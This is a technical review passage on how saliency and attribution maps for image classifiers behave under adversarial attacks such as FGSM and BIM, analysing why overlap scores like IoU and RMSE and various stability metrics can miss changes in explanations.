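The same experiments show that class sensitivity and faithfulness can come apart. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM, failed the overlap test. Yet removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.154 and 0.147, more than the 0.132 for CASE, the new method, which passed. (Williamson and colleagues count Grad-CAM++ as more faithful than CASE on this network too, but their own table gives it a drop of only 0.102.)

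A high overlap isn't always a fault, because a photograph's two highest-scoring classes are often two names for the same object. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that Grad-CAM separates a cat from a dog when both are in the picture, while the guided-backpropagation maps for the two animals are nearly identical. Grad-CAM is probably better at separating two objects than two names for one object. An untargeted attack often moves the prediction from one name for an object to another, because it raises the scores of the other classes and gives the most weight to the highest-scoring of them.

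Suppose an attack turns image x, predicted as class a, into x′, predicted as class b. Comparing the maps for the predicted class, M(x, a) and M(x′, b), changes both the image and the class being explained. We can split this comparison into two steps. The step from M(x, a) to M(x′, a) depends on the method's stability, and the step from M(x′, a) to M(x′, b) depends on its class sensitivity. If both steps are small, the total change is small too. A stable method with little class sensitivity will therefore give nearly the same map for the predicted class before and after an attack, however much the attack changed the decision.

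Nur and Sadat's Grad-CAM result could have arisen this way. Their pictures were all of animals, and their maps for attacked images apparently explained the new class. But Williamson and colleagues did not test EfficientNetV2B0, and the DenseNet result shows that another network may behave differently.

### Four possible outcomes of an attack

An attack can change the prediction, the map, both or neither. For simplicity, the table treats each as simply kept or changed.

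| Prediction | Map | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The map is stable under this change | Whether the map depends on the network at all |
| Kept | Changed | The map is unstable near this image | Whether either map is wrong, since the network may now rely on other pixels |
| Changed | Kept | The map alone does not reveal the changed decision | Whether the same pixels support both classes, or the method is insensitive to the class |
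| Changed | Changed | The map responds to something in the change | Whether it responds to the new decision or would move as much under random noise |

A large change inside the network can leave its prediction unchanged. For example, an attack may reduce the winning class's lead from 5 to 0.1 without changing the label, and a faithful map might then reasonably change. Many explanation-stability benchmarks keep only the images whose predictions did not change, so they study only the first two rows.

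*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes attacks that aim for particular combinations of changed and unchanged predictions and maps. In the most common attack on explanations, the attacker alters the image so that the map changes but the prediction stays the same. The survey's attacks that change predictions are backdoor attacks, where someone poisons the training data so that a trigger pattern in an image controls the network. In one version, "full disguise", the trigger changes the prediction while the explanation stays close to what an untampered network would have given. In another, "red herring", both change, and the new explanation presumably serves to mislead.

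FGSM and BIM don't change the network, so these backdoors are not evidence about either attack. The backdoors do show that someone checking a classifier can't treat an unchanged map as reassuring, since full disguise is meant to leave the map unchanged.

### Why the new class won and what still supports the old one

Someone looking at a map of an attacked image may want to know which parts of the image still support the old class, or why the model now predicts the new one.

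Selvaraju and colleagues addressed the first question with a photograph of a dog and a cat. VGG-16 originally gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. After the attack, it gave "airliner" more than 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, which they took as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

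The maps show that the features supporting the old classes were still in roughly the right places. But the probabilities imply that the score for "airliner" was about 46 higher than the score for "boxer", and neither map explains that difference. Grad-CAM can produce a clear map for a class with almost no probability because it starts from the class score before softmax.

Answering the other question requires a *contrastive* map, which explains one class relative to another. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), Elisha, Cohen and colleagues distinguish "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why Dog?". Fur texture, for example, might help separate the two breeds but not dogs from cats. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to answer questions of the form "Why P, rather than Q?".

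### Whether the map should change

People who see an unchanged map as a merit assume that a good map shows where the object is and that the attack does not move the object. The second assumption is true for FGSM and BIM at small budgets. The first makes localisation the purpose of a map, which suits someone who wants to find objects without training a detector. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin judged their maps partly on that task.

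Gu and Tresp, by contrast, treat a map as an explanation of a network's decision, so they think it should change when an attack changes the decision. They were also responding to a broader demand that explanations should hardly change under small changes to the input. That demand is reasonable when the decision stays the same, but a small change to the input can also change the decision.

Their last premise is the doubtful one. Consider a photograph of a husky that an attack turns into a malamute, a similar breed. In this invented example, each class score is the sum of contributions from three regions:

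| Image and class | Head | Coat | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, husky | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Clean, malamute | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Attacked, husky | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Attacked, malamute | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 8.7 |

The map for the predicted class is (5.0, 3.0, 0.5) before the attack and (5.0, 3.2, 0.5) after it. The two maps are almost the same, and both are correct, because the model uses the same parts of the dog to recognize both breeds. Their similarity does not justify rejecting the explanation method. It also does not show that the method resists the attack, because a method that could not tell any two classes apart would also have produced nearly identical maps.

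The change of decision appears only in the husky's lead over the malamute. The coat contributes +1.0 to that lead before the attack and −0.8 after it, and the other two regions contribute nothing. Since the contributions add up to the lead, at least one of them had to change when the lead changed sign, but the highlighted region could stay the same. Even a contrastive map can hide the change if it always shows the winner's lead over the loser, because the coat then has +1.0 before the attack and +0.8 after it. To reveal the change, the map has to subtract the two classes in the same order both times and keep the signs.

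A map that stays on the dog may be faithful even if the new label is "airliner". FGSM and BIM can change the dog's pixels as much as any others, and those altered pixels may be what raises the score for "airliner". A faithfulness test can check this by changing those pixels and seeing whether the score falls.

Gu and Tresp are right that a map that looks the same for both decisions cannot, by itself, explain why the decision changed, but this doesn't mean that every correct map must look different.

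### Gu and Tresp's evidence

Gu and Tresp saw no difference between their clean and attacked VGG16 maps, except with their own contrastive method. A year later, however, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin saw the Grad-CAM map change visibly on the same network in their two DeepFool pictures. Both teams judged by eye from only a few examples, so neither observation shows how Grad-CAM usually behaves.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already suggested why such maps might coincide. They studied layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. The maps for the top three classes were almost identical to each other, and to a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred.

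They attributed this to the forward pass. A neuron that outputs zero receives no relevance on the way back, and when a layer keeps only the largest of several values, relevance goes only to the neuron with that value. The image determines both patterns, so they are the same for every class explained. Gu and colleagues extended this explanation to plain gradients and guided backpropagation. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) also describes nearly identical guided-backpropagation maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat".

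Gu and Tresp's measurements on unattacked photographs fit that account, since their guided-backpropagation maps for two classes had non-zero pixels in almost the same places. The maps' average values still differed by up to 80%, which Gu and Tresp took as a sign that the maps contain class information.

That difference supports their contrastive method less than it seems to. Before subtracting one map from the other, they divide each colour channel by its total, which removes any difference in average value. For example, two maps with the values (4, 2, 2) and (1, 0.5, 0.5) have averages that differ by 75%, but both become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) after the division, so subtracting one from the other gives zero at every pixel. The method depends on the values being distributed differently over the pixels, which neither measurement establishes.

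The contrastive maps also change partly because of how they are computed. Gu and Tresp subtract one class's map from the other's and keep only the positive values. If the pair consists of the old and the new class, the clean map highlights pixels where the old class has the larger share, and the attacked map highlights pixels where the new class does. The two contrastive maps would therefore have no highlighted pixels in common even if the attack left both underlying maps unchanged.

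Gu and Tresp provide better support with a test on images from their third attack, Carlini–Wagner, which searches for a change with a small Euclidean length. They changed the pixels of these images in the order each map ranked them. The network recovered more of its lost accuracy when they followed their contrastive maps than when they followed the others, which suggests that the pixels those maps ranked highest mattered more to the wrong decisions.

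One of their pictures, of a vulture, is similar to the dog example. The contrastive map highlighted the bird's head when an attack failed to change the label, and the wings when an attack changed it to "kite", another bird of prey. Both regions are on the bird, so a score that compares the map with an object mask might not reflect this shift.

### Later contrastive maps

In 2022, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed a contrastive map that takes all the other classes into account. For the plain gradient and target class t it is

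C_t = ∇z_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇z_s, with α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

The weights α_s add up to 1, and the strongest rival gets the largest. This is the gradient of the probability p_t up to a positive factor:

∇p_t = p_t(∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j) = p_t(1 − p_t) C_t

Starting the backward pass from the probability instead of the class score gives a contrastive map. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p_y) C_y, where p_y is the true class's probability and C_y is its contrastive map, so FGSM moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of that map.

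Contrast also removes any quantity added equally to all the class scores, which cancels in C_t because the weights sum to 1. Adding such a quantity doesn't change the probabilities, but if it depends on the image, it changes the gradient of every score. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this to attack Grad-CAM. An altered network gave the same probabilities as the original, but its ordinary Grad-CAM map tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class. The maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

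Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated much of Wang and Wang's work. Using nine networks, they nudged images in the direction of the signs in each map. Following the plain gradient mainly raised the target class's score, while following the contrastive map raised its probability and the networks' accuracy. This follows from the algebra, since the second procedure is essentially BIM with its direction reversed.

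Their test on bird photographs is more informative. They used a VGG-16 network trained to recognise bird species and chose pictures where the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The ordinary maps for the top two species were much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. When two classes dominate, the subtraction nearly guarantees complementary maps, so their appearance is again poor evidence.

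But Eriksson and colleagues also kept only the pixels with positive values for the second species and blurred the rest. Counting only the top two species, the second had an average probability of 0.288 on the original pictures, 0.461 with the pixels from the ordinary Grad-CAM map, and 0.759 with those from the contrastive version. The first species stayed slightly ahead on average with the ordinary map's pixels, whereas the contrastive map's pixels could reverse the ranking. Even for similar birds, then, the pixels that favour one species over the other can differ from those that support each species separately. These pictures were not attacked, so the evidence applies to contrastive maps in general and only indirectly to FGSM and BIM.

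A method that does well on single-class questions may do worse on contrastive ones. Using ResNet-50 and ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues compared integrated gradients with SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution across many combinations of features. When they removed the highlighted pixels and tracked the predicted class's probability, integrated gradients did better (18.45 against 20.29, lower is better). When they tracked the gap between two classes, a contrastive version of SHAP did better (15.91 against 13.48, higher is better).

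## Why overlap and error scores can miss an attack

Nur and Sadat reduced each attribution map to its top 15% of pixels and compared this region with an object mask. When both are binary, IoU and RMSE depend on only three areas, so some changes to a map, however large, cannot affect either score.

### IoU and RMSE from three areas

Let a be the share of the image that the explanation highlights, g the share that the object fills, and i the share that belongs to both. Adding a and g counts the shared part twice, so the two regions together cover a + g − i. They disagree on a − i of the image, where the explanation highlights background, and on g − i, where it leaves out part of the object. This gives

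IoU = i / (a + g − i)

RMSE = √(a + g − 2i)

An attack on the image doesn't change the object mask, so g stays the same. Keeping a fixed percentage of pixels does the same for a. *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification* (2023) uses a fixed percentile for this reason, so that all maps cover equally many pixels and differ only in where those pixels are. Then only i can vary. Solving the first equation for i and substituting the result into the second gives

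RMSE = √( (a + g) × (1 − IoU) / (1 + IoU) )

For any single picture, we can therefore calculate either score from the other, so an attack that leaves one unchanged must leave the other unchanged too. Nur and Sadat found that both scores barely changed, but with equal areas these results count as a single finding.

Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, warn against pairing scores that are mathematically related. Their example is IoU and the Dice score, 2i/(a + g), which is the shared area divided by the average of the two areas. *Zero-Shot Vertebral Instance Segmentation on DICOM Spine Radiographs* reports both scores for outlines of vertebrae and finds them almost perfectly correlated, as their mathematical relationship requires. RMSE is also related to these scores, because its square equals (a + g)(1 − Dice).

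### Two explanations with no pixel in common

Suppose a dog fills 40% of a picture. Before an attack, the explanation covers 15% of the picture, all of it on the dog's head and shoulders. After the attack, it again covers 15%, all of it on the hindquarters. The shared area is 15% both times, so

IoU = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375

RMSE = √(0.55 − 0.30) = 0.5

Neither score changes, although the two explanations don't share a single pixel.

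| Position of the 15% explanation | Shared area | IoU | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the head and shoulders | 15% | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| All on the hindquarters | 15% | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Scattered at random | 6% | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| All on the background | 0% | 0 | 0.74 |

An explanation that covers 15% of the image can reach an IoU of at most 0.375 for this dog, although that score sounds poor. Reinke and colleagues list such limits on the reachable score among the reasons why people misread scores. The chance level is about 0.12, because randomly scattered pixels land on the dog 40% of the time, which makes the shared area 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. For one compact region in a random position, the average IoU is somewhat higher, up to 0.15. Any explanation of this size that does better than chance therefore scores between about 0.12 and 0.375.

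The problem occurs throughout that range. With these areas, every explanation has an alternative with the same IoU that shares none of its pixels, because both the dog and the background have room for two separate regions. Explanations of small objects have less room to differ. If the dog fills only 10% of the picture, the highest possible IoU is 0.67, and an explanation reaches it only by covering the whole dog. Two such explanations share at least two-thirds of their pixels.

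One remedy is to highlight exactly as many pixels as the object contains. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) does this for images, and *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does it for disturbances in electrical signals. Matching the areas raises the highest possible IoU to 1, and an explanation with that score must be identical to the object mask. Lower scores are still ambiguous, because very different explanations can receive the same one. If the object fills at most half of the picture, two explanations can both have an IoU of one-third without sharing a pixel, since each can cover a different half of the object. Most of Nur and Sadat's mean IoU values, which ranged from about 19% to 35%, were below one-third.

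*Sanity Simulations* computes a second IoU, with a region known to be irrelevant to the prediction. One could adapt this idea to the dog by marking its front and back halves separately. If each half fills 20% of the picture, the IoU with the front half falls from 0.75 to 0 when the explanation moves to the back half. But someone would have to mark the parts of every object, and the IoU would still miss a shift within one part.

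### Checking the published tables

The formula can also be used to check Nur and Sadat's results. On average, SmoothGrad had both the lowest IoU and the lowest RMSE, which would be impossible for any single picture if the areas were equal. The mismatch is smaller for LIME, whose IoU and RMSE were both slightly higher after BIM than after FGSM.

Averaging makes this check rough, because the same change in shared area affects the two scores differently when the object is small than when it is large. In an invented example, two methods each highlight 15% of each of two pictures, one with a small object and one with a large object. The area method A highlights overlaps the small object in 7% of the image and the large object in 5%. For method B, the overlaps are 3% and 15%.

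| | Object fills 10% | Object fills 50% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, IoU | 0.389 | 0.083 | 0.236 |
| Method B, IoU | 0.136 | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| Method A, RMSE | 0.332 | 0.742 | 0.537 |
| Method B, RMSE | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.514 |

In each picture, the method with the higher IoU has the lower RMSE, but on average method B has both the lower IoU and the lower RMSE. Averaging could easily explain the LIME mismatch, where the IoU difference is only 0.06 percentage points. The IoU gap between SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM is almost 15 points, so averaging could reverse the order of their RMSE only if the pictures differed extremely.

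If SmoothGrad's explanations instead covered less of the picture, we can estimate how much less by treating the averages as if they came from one picture. The clean IoU values are 19.83% for SmoothGrad and 34.66% for Grad-CAM, so SmoothGrad has the lower RMSE only if its a + g is less than 73% of Grad-CAM's. Suppose Grad-CAM's explanation covers 15% of the picture and the object fills 20%. SmoothGrad's explanation would then have to cover less than 5.4% of the picture, but at least 4%, because a smaller region could not reach an IoU of 19.83%. If Grad-CAM's explanation still covers 15% but the object fills more than about 23%, no area meets both conditions, and a single animal often fills more than that.

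So the cut-off may not have applied to the RMSE calculation. A blank map has an RMSE of √g. A map of zeros and ones has a lower RMSE only if more than half of its highlighted pixels lie on the object (from a + g − 2i < g, or a < 2i). SmoothGrad maps often contain a few high values and many values near zero. Without a cut-off, such a map is nearly blank and can have a lower RMSE than a bolder map that highlights a lot of background. In that case, SmoothGrad would appear to succeed because its maps are faint.

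Nur and Sadat have published their code, so counting the highlighted pixels and checking which version of each map goes into the RMSE calculation should settle the matter. If RMSE did use the full maps, it was not just a restatement of IoU, but it would still be a poor way to detect movement in a sparse map. If an explanation covers 1% of the picture and the object covers 40%, RMSE is 0.624 when the whole explanation lies on the object and 0.640 when none of it does. The two scores are close because nearly all of the error comes from the part of the object that the explanation does not cover.

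Comparing two sparse maps directly doesn't solve this. If two maps of zeros and ones each highlight a different 1% of the picture, their RMSE is √0.02, or about 0.14. That looks like close agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the maps share no highlighted pixels.

### Information that processing removes

A cut-off reduces a map to two values, so the size and order of the values above it no longer matter. Suppose a 15% explanation has two-thirds of its pixels on the dog and one-third on the grass. In the clean map, each highlighted pixel on the dog has the value 3 and each one on the grass has the value 1. If an attack swaps these values, IoU stays at 0.22, even though the grass now contains most of the importance.

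*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses a score that keeps the attribution values. This score, called the energy-based pointing game, is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the object's bounding box. If we apply it to the dog's mask and count only the highlighted pixels, it falls from 86% to 40%. *A Unified Framework* uses a similar score alongside IoU. But this kind of score also stays constant when importance moves from one part of the object to another.

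One can also let the size of the highlighted area vary. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) keeps the highest-valued pixels that together account for 75% of a map's total, then measures how much of the object they cover. If an attack spreads the same total over more pixels, this region grows. A region fixed at the top 15% of pixels would stay the same as long as the same pixels ranked highest.

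The choice of cut-off can change an overlap score more than the attack did. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using masks of the lesions as the reference. She scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above a chosen value. Grad-CAM's mean IoU was 0.186 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 0.067 with a cut-off of 0.7. LIME's was 0.157 at both, presumably because its maps already contained only two values, so it ranked fourth at the lower cut-off and first at the higher one.

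Aksoy proposes replacing the single cut-off with the area under the IoU curve across cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. Her results support her concern about single cut-offs, but not her claim that the choice can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points". That figure comes from comparing basic integrated gradients' scores at single cut-offs with its area under the curve, and the method ranked last at all three cut-offs she reports. Nur and Sadat applied the same rule before and after the attacks, so the choice of cut-off should not have favoured either set of maps, but the size of the change they found could still depend on the cut-off. For example, an attack that reshuffled the top 5% of pixels within the top 15% would not have changed IoU.

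Processing also removes scale. If an attack made every attribution ten times smaller, a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would look the same. A top-15% rule would miss the change even without rescaling, because dividing every value by ten doesn't change their order. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), which studies targeted attacks, enlarges and normalises its Grad-CAM maps. It uses them only to show location and states that they do not measure the size of the gradient.

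Rescaling can also create a difference. If an attack changes only one pixel's attribution, raising it to ten times the old maximum, rescaling reduces every other pixel's displayed value to about a tenth of what it was. RMSE computed without a cut-off would then change considerably.

Grad-CAM maps lose detail before they are scored. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid covers about 2% of the picture, so an explanation covering 15% is about seven cells in area. If the evidence for a class moves from a dog's eye to its nose and both lie in the same cell, the map may not change. Smoothing has a similar effect on finer maps, and *Sanity Simulations* blurs its attribution maps before choosing the top pixels.

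Even when highlighted pixels fall outside the object, IoU and RMSE do not depend on how far away they are. A pixel just beyond the dog's outline counts the same as one in the far corner of the picture. The scores therefore make it hard to tell an explanation that spills slightly over the edge from one that has partly moved to a different object. Reinke and colleagues note that overlap scores do not measure whether an outline is correct, and the vertebra study reports distances between outlines as well as overlap. Distances may be less useful for attribution maps, which are not meant to trace outlines, but they would at least separate these two cases.

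### Dilution by averaging

Even a score that responds to a change in one picture can show little when averaged over many. Under BIM, Grad-CAM's mean IoU fell by 1.91 points over 189 pictures, while the number of correct predictions fell by 84. Suppose that only 84 pictures contributed to the fall in IoU and that the other 105 had no change on average. The mean fall among the 84 would then be

1.91 × 189 / 84 ≈ 4.3 points

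The same calculation for FGSM, with a fall of 0.99 points and 59 net losses, gives about 3.2 points. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because they assume that pictures with unchanged predictions kept their IoU, which nobody has shown. The maps of such pictures can change, as they did in the face-recognition experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues.

Falls in some pictures' scores can also cancel rises in others. If 100 of the pictures each lost 10 points and the other 89 each gained about 7.2, the mean would again fall by 1.91. Nur and Sadat would have the same table, even though every picture's score had changed a lot. Ruling this out would require subtracting the clean score from the attacked score for each picture and reporting the spread of these differences, separately for changed and unchanged predictions.

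The highest possible score also depends on the size of the object. An explanation that covers 15% of the picture can reach an IoU of 1 if the object also fills 15%, but at most 0.375 if the object fills 40% and 0.33 if it fills 5%. In Aksoy's data, Grad-CAM's area under the curve averaged 0.046 for small lesions and 0.171 for large ones. Part of this difference is unrelated to explanation quality, because a random region also overlaps more with a large lesion than with a small one. The standard deviation over all 500 pictures was 0.093, not much less than the mean of 0.115, so the mean is a poor guide to what happened to any one picture.

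Some studies count only how many images score above a fixed threshold. *Cascade Learning* counts an explanation as successful if its IoU with a bounding box is above 0.2, so a fall from 0.35 to 0.25 doesn't change the success count. *Sanity Simulations* uses 0.5 as a rough boundary between good and bad explanations. An explanation that covers 15% of the image could never reach that score for an object that covers 40%.

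### The case for overlap scores

Comparison with an object mask is still useful for checking whether a map highlights the object or its surroundings. *A Comprehensive Study* uses masks this way to measure how much a classifier's attribution maps fall on the foreground. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) also scores attribution maps as if they were object outlines, though it acknowledges that a map should sometimes cover only part of an object, such as the face rather than the whole body, and that some scores favour very small or very large regions. It argues that several scores together still provide a standard way to compare methods. That seems fair for localisation, provided the scores don't just measure the same thing in different ways.

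The scores would also have detected an attack that moved the dog's explanation entirely onto the grass, because IoU would have fallen from 0.375 to 0 and RMSE would have risen from 0.5 to 0.74. We can therefore use Nur and Sadat's IoU scores to estimate how much of the highlighted area in the Grad-CAM maps lay on the animals. For an object that fills 40% of the picture, an IoU of 34.66% means that about 94% of the highlighted pixels lie on it, and 32.75% means about 90%. For an object that fills 20%, the shares are about 60% and 58%. On average, then, BIM did not move the maps off the animals in large numbers, but how much the maps moved within the animals is unknown.

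*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious case for overlap, proposing it as a quick way to rank models by robustness. Its method, Structural Gradient Alignment, compares the edges in an image with the edges in the gradient of the model's loss. The idea is that a robust model responds to stable structures in the image, while a fragile model has a more scattered gradient.

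For each image, the method computes one gradient, using the model's own prediction as the target. It keeps only the signs of the gradient's values, sometimes just for the largest values. It converts the result to a greyscale image, usually smooths it, and marks the edges, where brightness changes most sharply. It applies the same greyscale, smoothing and edge steps to the original image, then compares the two sets of edges using Dice, structural similarity or the mean of both. A model's score is the average over ten images.

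Discarding scale is sensible when comparing models with different designs, because their gradient sizes are not comparable. This reason does not apply when comparing the same model before and after an attack.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 38 models in four groups, including ordinary classifiers and systems that answer questions about pictures. They ranked the models in each group by accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, then checked how often their score put a pair of models in the same order. Using unlabelled photographs of faces and places, the score agreed with the PGD ranking for 83.72% of pairs on average, where guessing would give about 50%. The average varied with the model group and the photographs, from 96.94% for one group of classifiers to 69.90% for the question-answering systems.

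To test whether location matters, they shuffled the positions of the gradient values without changing the values. Average agreement fell to 62.08%, so the spatial pattern contains information about robustness. But in the group with 96.94% agreement, the figure fell only to 88.77%, so most of that group's agreement did not depend on where the gradient was large.

They also found that ranking models by FGSM on the same ten images did no better than guessing, at 47.83%. This comparison is probably unfair to FGSM, because accuracy on ten images can take only eleven values, while their own score can take many more. Ties are therefore likely with FGSM, and the agreement measure treats a tie as a disagreement.

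The PGD ranking is also an imperfect reference. One vision-language model ranked first under PGD but usually fifth of seven under Structural Gradient Alignment, and Wang and colleagues leave open which ranking better reflects its robustness. They describe their method as a first screening before full attacks and say no general theory yet links this kind of alignment to robustness.

The experiment did not compare the explanations of clean and attacked images, so it supports overlap only as a way to rank models. Using the method's Dice version to detect changes in an explanation would also have the same problem as using IoU. If an attack moved a model's gradient edges from the outline of a dog's head to an equally long stretch of outline around its legs, their overlap with the edges in the image could stay the same.

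## Scores that compare the clean map with the attacked map

Comparing the clean map directly with the attacked map can reveal shifts within an object that IoU with the object mask misses. But the scores for such comparisons often differ on which changes are large, and some indicate a large change when little of importance has changed.

### Order, top pixels and local pattern

*Spearman rank correlation* replaces each value in a map with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks. If no two values in a map are equal,

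ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. If the order is exactly reversed, the score is −1. It ignores any change that preserves the order, such as halving every value. It also gives all ranks equal weight, so a reshuffle among thousands of unimportant pixels can lower it a great deal.

Top-k overlap ignores the order of pixels within the top k and everything below it. Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared pixels by the number of pixels in either top k. If s pixels are shared, the overlap is s/k and the Jaccard index is s/(2k − s), so a Jaccard index of one-third means that the two maps share half of their top k pixels.

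*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both maps. If the maps have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂ in a window, then

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Any window that is blank in both maps scores 1, which inflates the score for sparse maps. For example, if each map highlights one 22 × 22 pixel block in a 224 × 224 picture, and the blocks are far apart, only about 4% of 11 × 11 windows touch either block. SSIM is then about 0.96, even though the maps share no highlighted pixels.

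We compare the scores using a clean map of six pixels, with the values (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1), and three possible attacked maps. For SSIM, we rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, then treat the six pixels as one window.

| Attacked map | Spearman | Top-2 overlap | SSIM | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values halved (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 100% | 1 | 4.8 |
| Top four rearranged (4, 3, 6, 5, 2, 1) | 0.54 | 0% | 0.54 | 4.0 |
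| Bottom four reversed (6, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.43 | 100% | 0.43 | 4.5 |

The halved map has the largest Euclidean distance from the clean map, but its other three scores are the same as for an unchanged map. Rearranging the top four pixels replaces both of the most important ones, yet it lowers the Spearman correlation less than reversing the bottom four does.

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses top-k overlap, Kendall's rank correlation, and cosine similarity. Kendall's rank correlation is based on how many pairs of pixels keep their order. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two maps, so it also ignores scale, and it tends to be high when all the values are positive. In the example, it would be 0.91 for the rearranged top four, which would suggest close agreement.

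### The largest change near an image

Those scores compare one pair of maps. Others search the neighbourhood of an image for the change that disturbs its map most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the *local Lipschitz ratio* in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). It is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image:

L(x) = max ‖M(x) − M(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over images x′ near x

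Here M(x) is the map for image x, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. The ratio is restricted to nearby images because very different images need not have the same explanation. Most attribution methods cannot be differentiated end to end, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with an optimiser that needs only the maps themselves. They used the ratio to compare methods and set no general threshold for an acceptable value.

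Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division. Their *max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the map within a radius r:

S(x, r) = max ‖M(x′) − M(x)‖, over images with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity cannot exceed L(x) × r if the Lipschitz ratio L(x) covers the same neighbourhood, but the two scores can come from different images. Suppose the images behind the three attacked maps in the table lie at distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.8 from the clean image, and that no other images are nearby. Max-sensitivity is then 4.8, from the halved map, and the Lipschitz ratio is 4.0/0.5 = 8, from the map with the rearranged top four.

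*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a limit on max-sensitivity still allows the map to jump. In the earlier example of a network that tells boats from cars by the brighter of two pixels, the map changes by √2 when the other pixel becomes the brighter one, and max-sensitivity cannot be higher than that. The Lipschitz ratio also depends on how close the input is to the jump. It is about 200 if the two pixels differ by 0.01 in brightness, and about 2,000 if they differ by 0.001.

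Both scores detect any numerical change, including a uniform change of scale, but they do not distinguish a change in the top pixels from an equally large one elsewhere. Neither takes changes in the prediction into account. A map that never changes has a perfect score of zero, so Yeh and colleagues describe the explanation with the best possible sensitivity as vacuous. They therefore paired max-sensitivity with *infidelity*, which measures how badly a map predicts the effect of larger input changes on the output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they found that averaging a map over nearby images lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity.

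### Relative stability

Agarwal and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) that a stability score should take account of what happens inside the model. They also wanted to compare methods whose maps have very different ranges, so they measured the change in each attribution as a proportion of its original value. *Relative input stability* is

RIS = max ‖(M(x) − M(x′)) / M(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

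where the divisions inside the bars are pixel by pixel. *Relative representation stability* has the same numerator but divides by the relative change in the output of an intermediate layer. *Relative output stability* divides by the change in the class scores. Lower values are better for all three.

Measuring proportional change gives small attributions a large influence on the score. In the six-pixel example, the numerator is 1.2 for the halved map, 1.0 for the rearranged top four and 3.2 for the reversed bottom four. The last value comes almost entirely from the least important pixel, which rises from 1 to 4, an increase of 300%. An attribution of zero would require division by zero, so software has to add a small constant, and the score may then depend on that constant.

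Relative output stability is the most relevant of the three to attacks on the classifier, because it penalizes a change in the map less when the class scores also changed. If the numerator is 1.2, the score is 12 when the class scores moved by 0.1 and 0.3 when they moved by 4. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly aims for a score that separates the faults of an attribution method from those of the network it explains. But relative output stability gives a perfect score of zero to a map that stays exactly the same while the class scores change enormously, which is the case Gu and Tresp objected to.

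### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, present FASS, a benchmark that counts a pair of images only if the network gives both the same top class. They argue that a map explains a particular prediction, so comparing maps when the class has changed confuses an unstable explanation with a changed decision. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) already included this condition in the formulas for the relative stability scores, which it applied to a network that recognises human activities from skeleton data. FASS adds the *retention rate*, the share of pairs that meet the condition.

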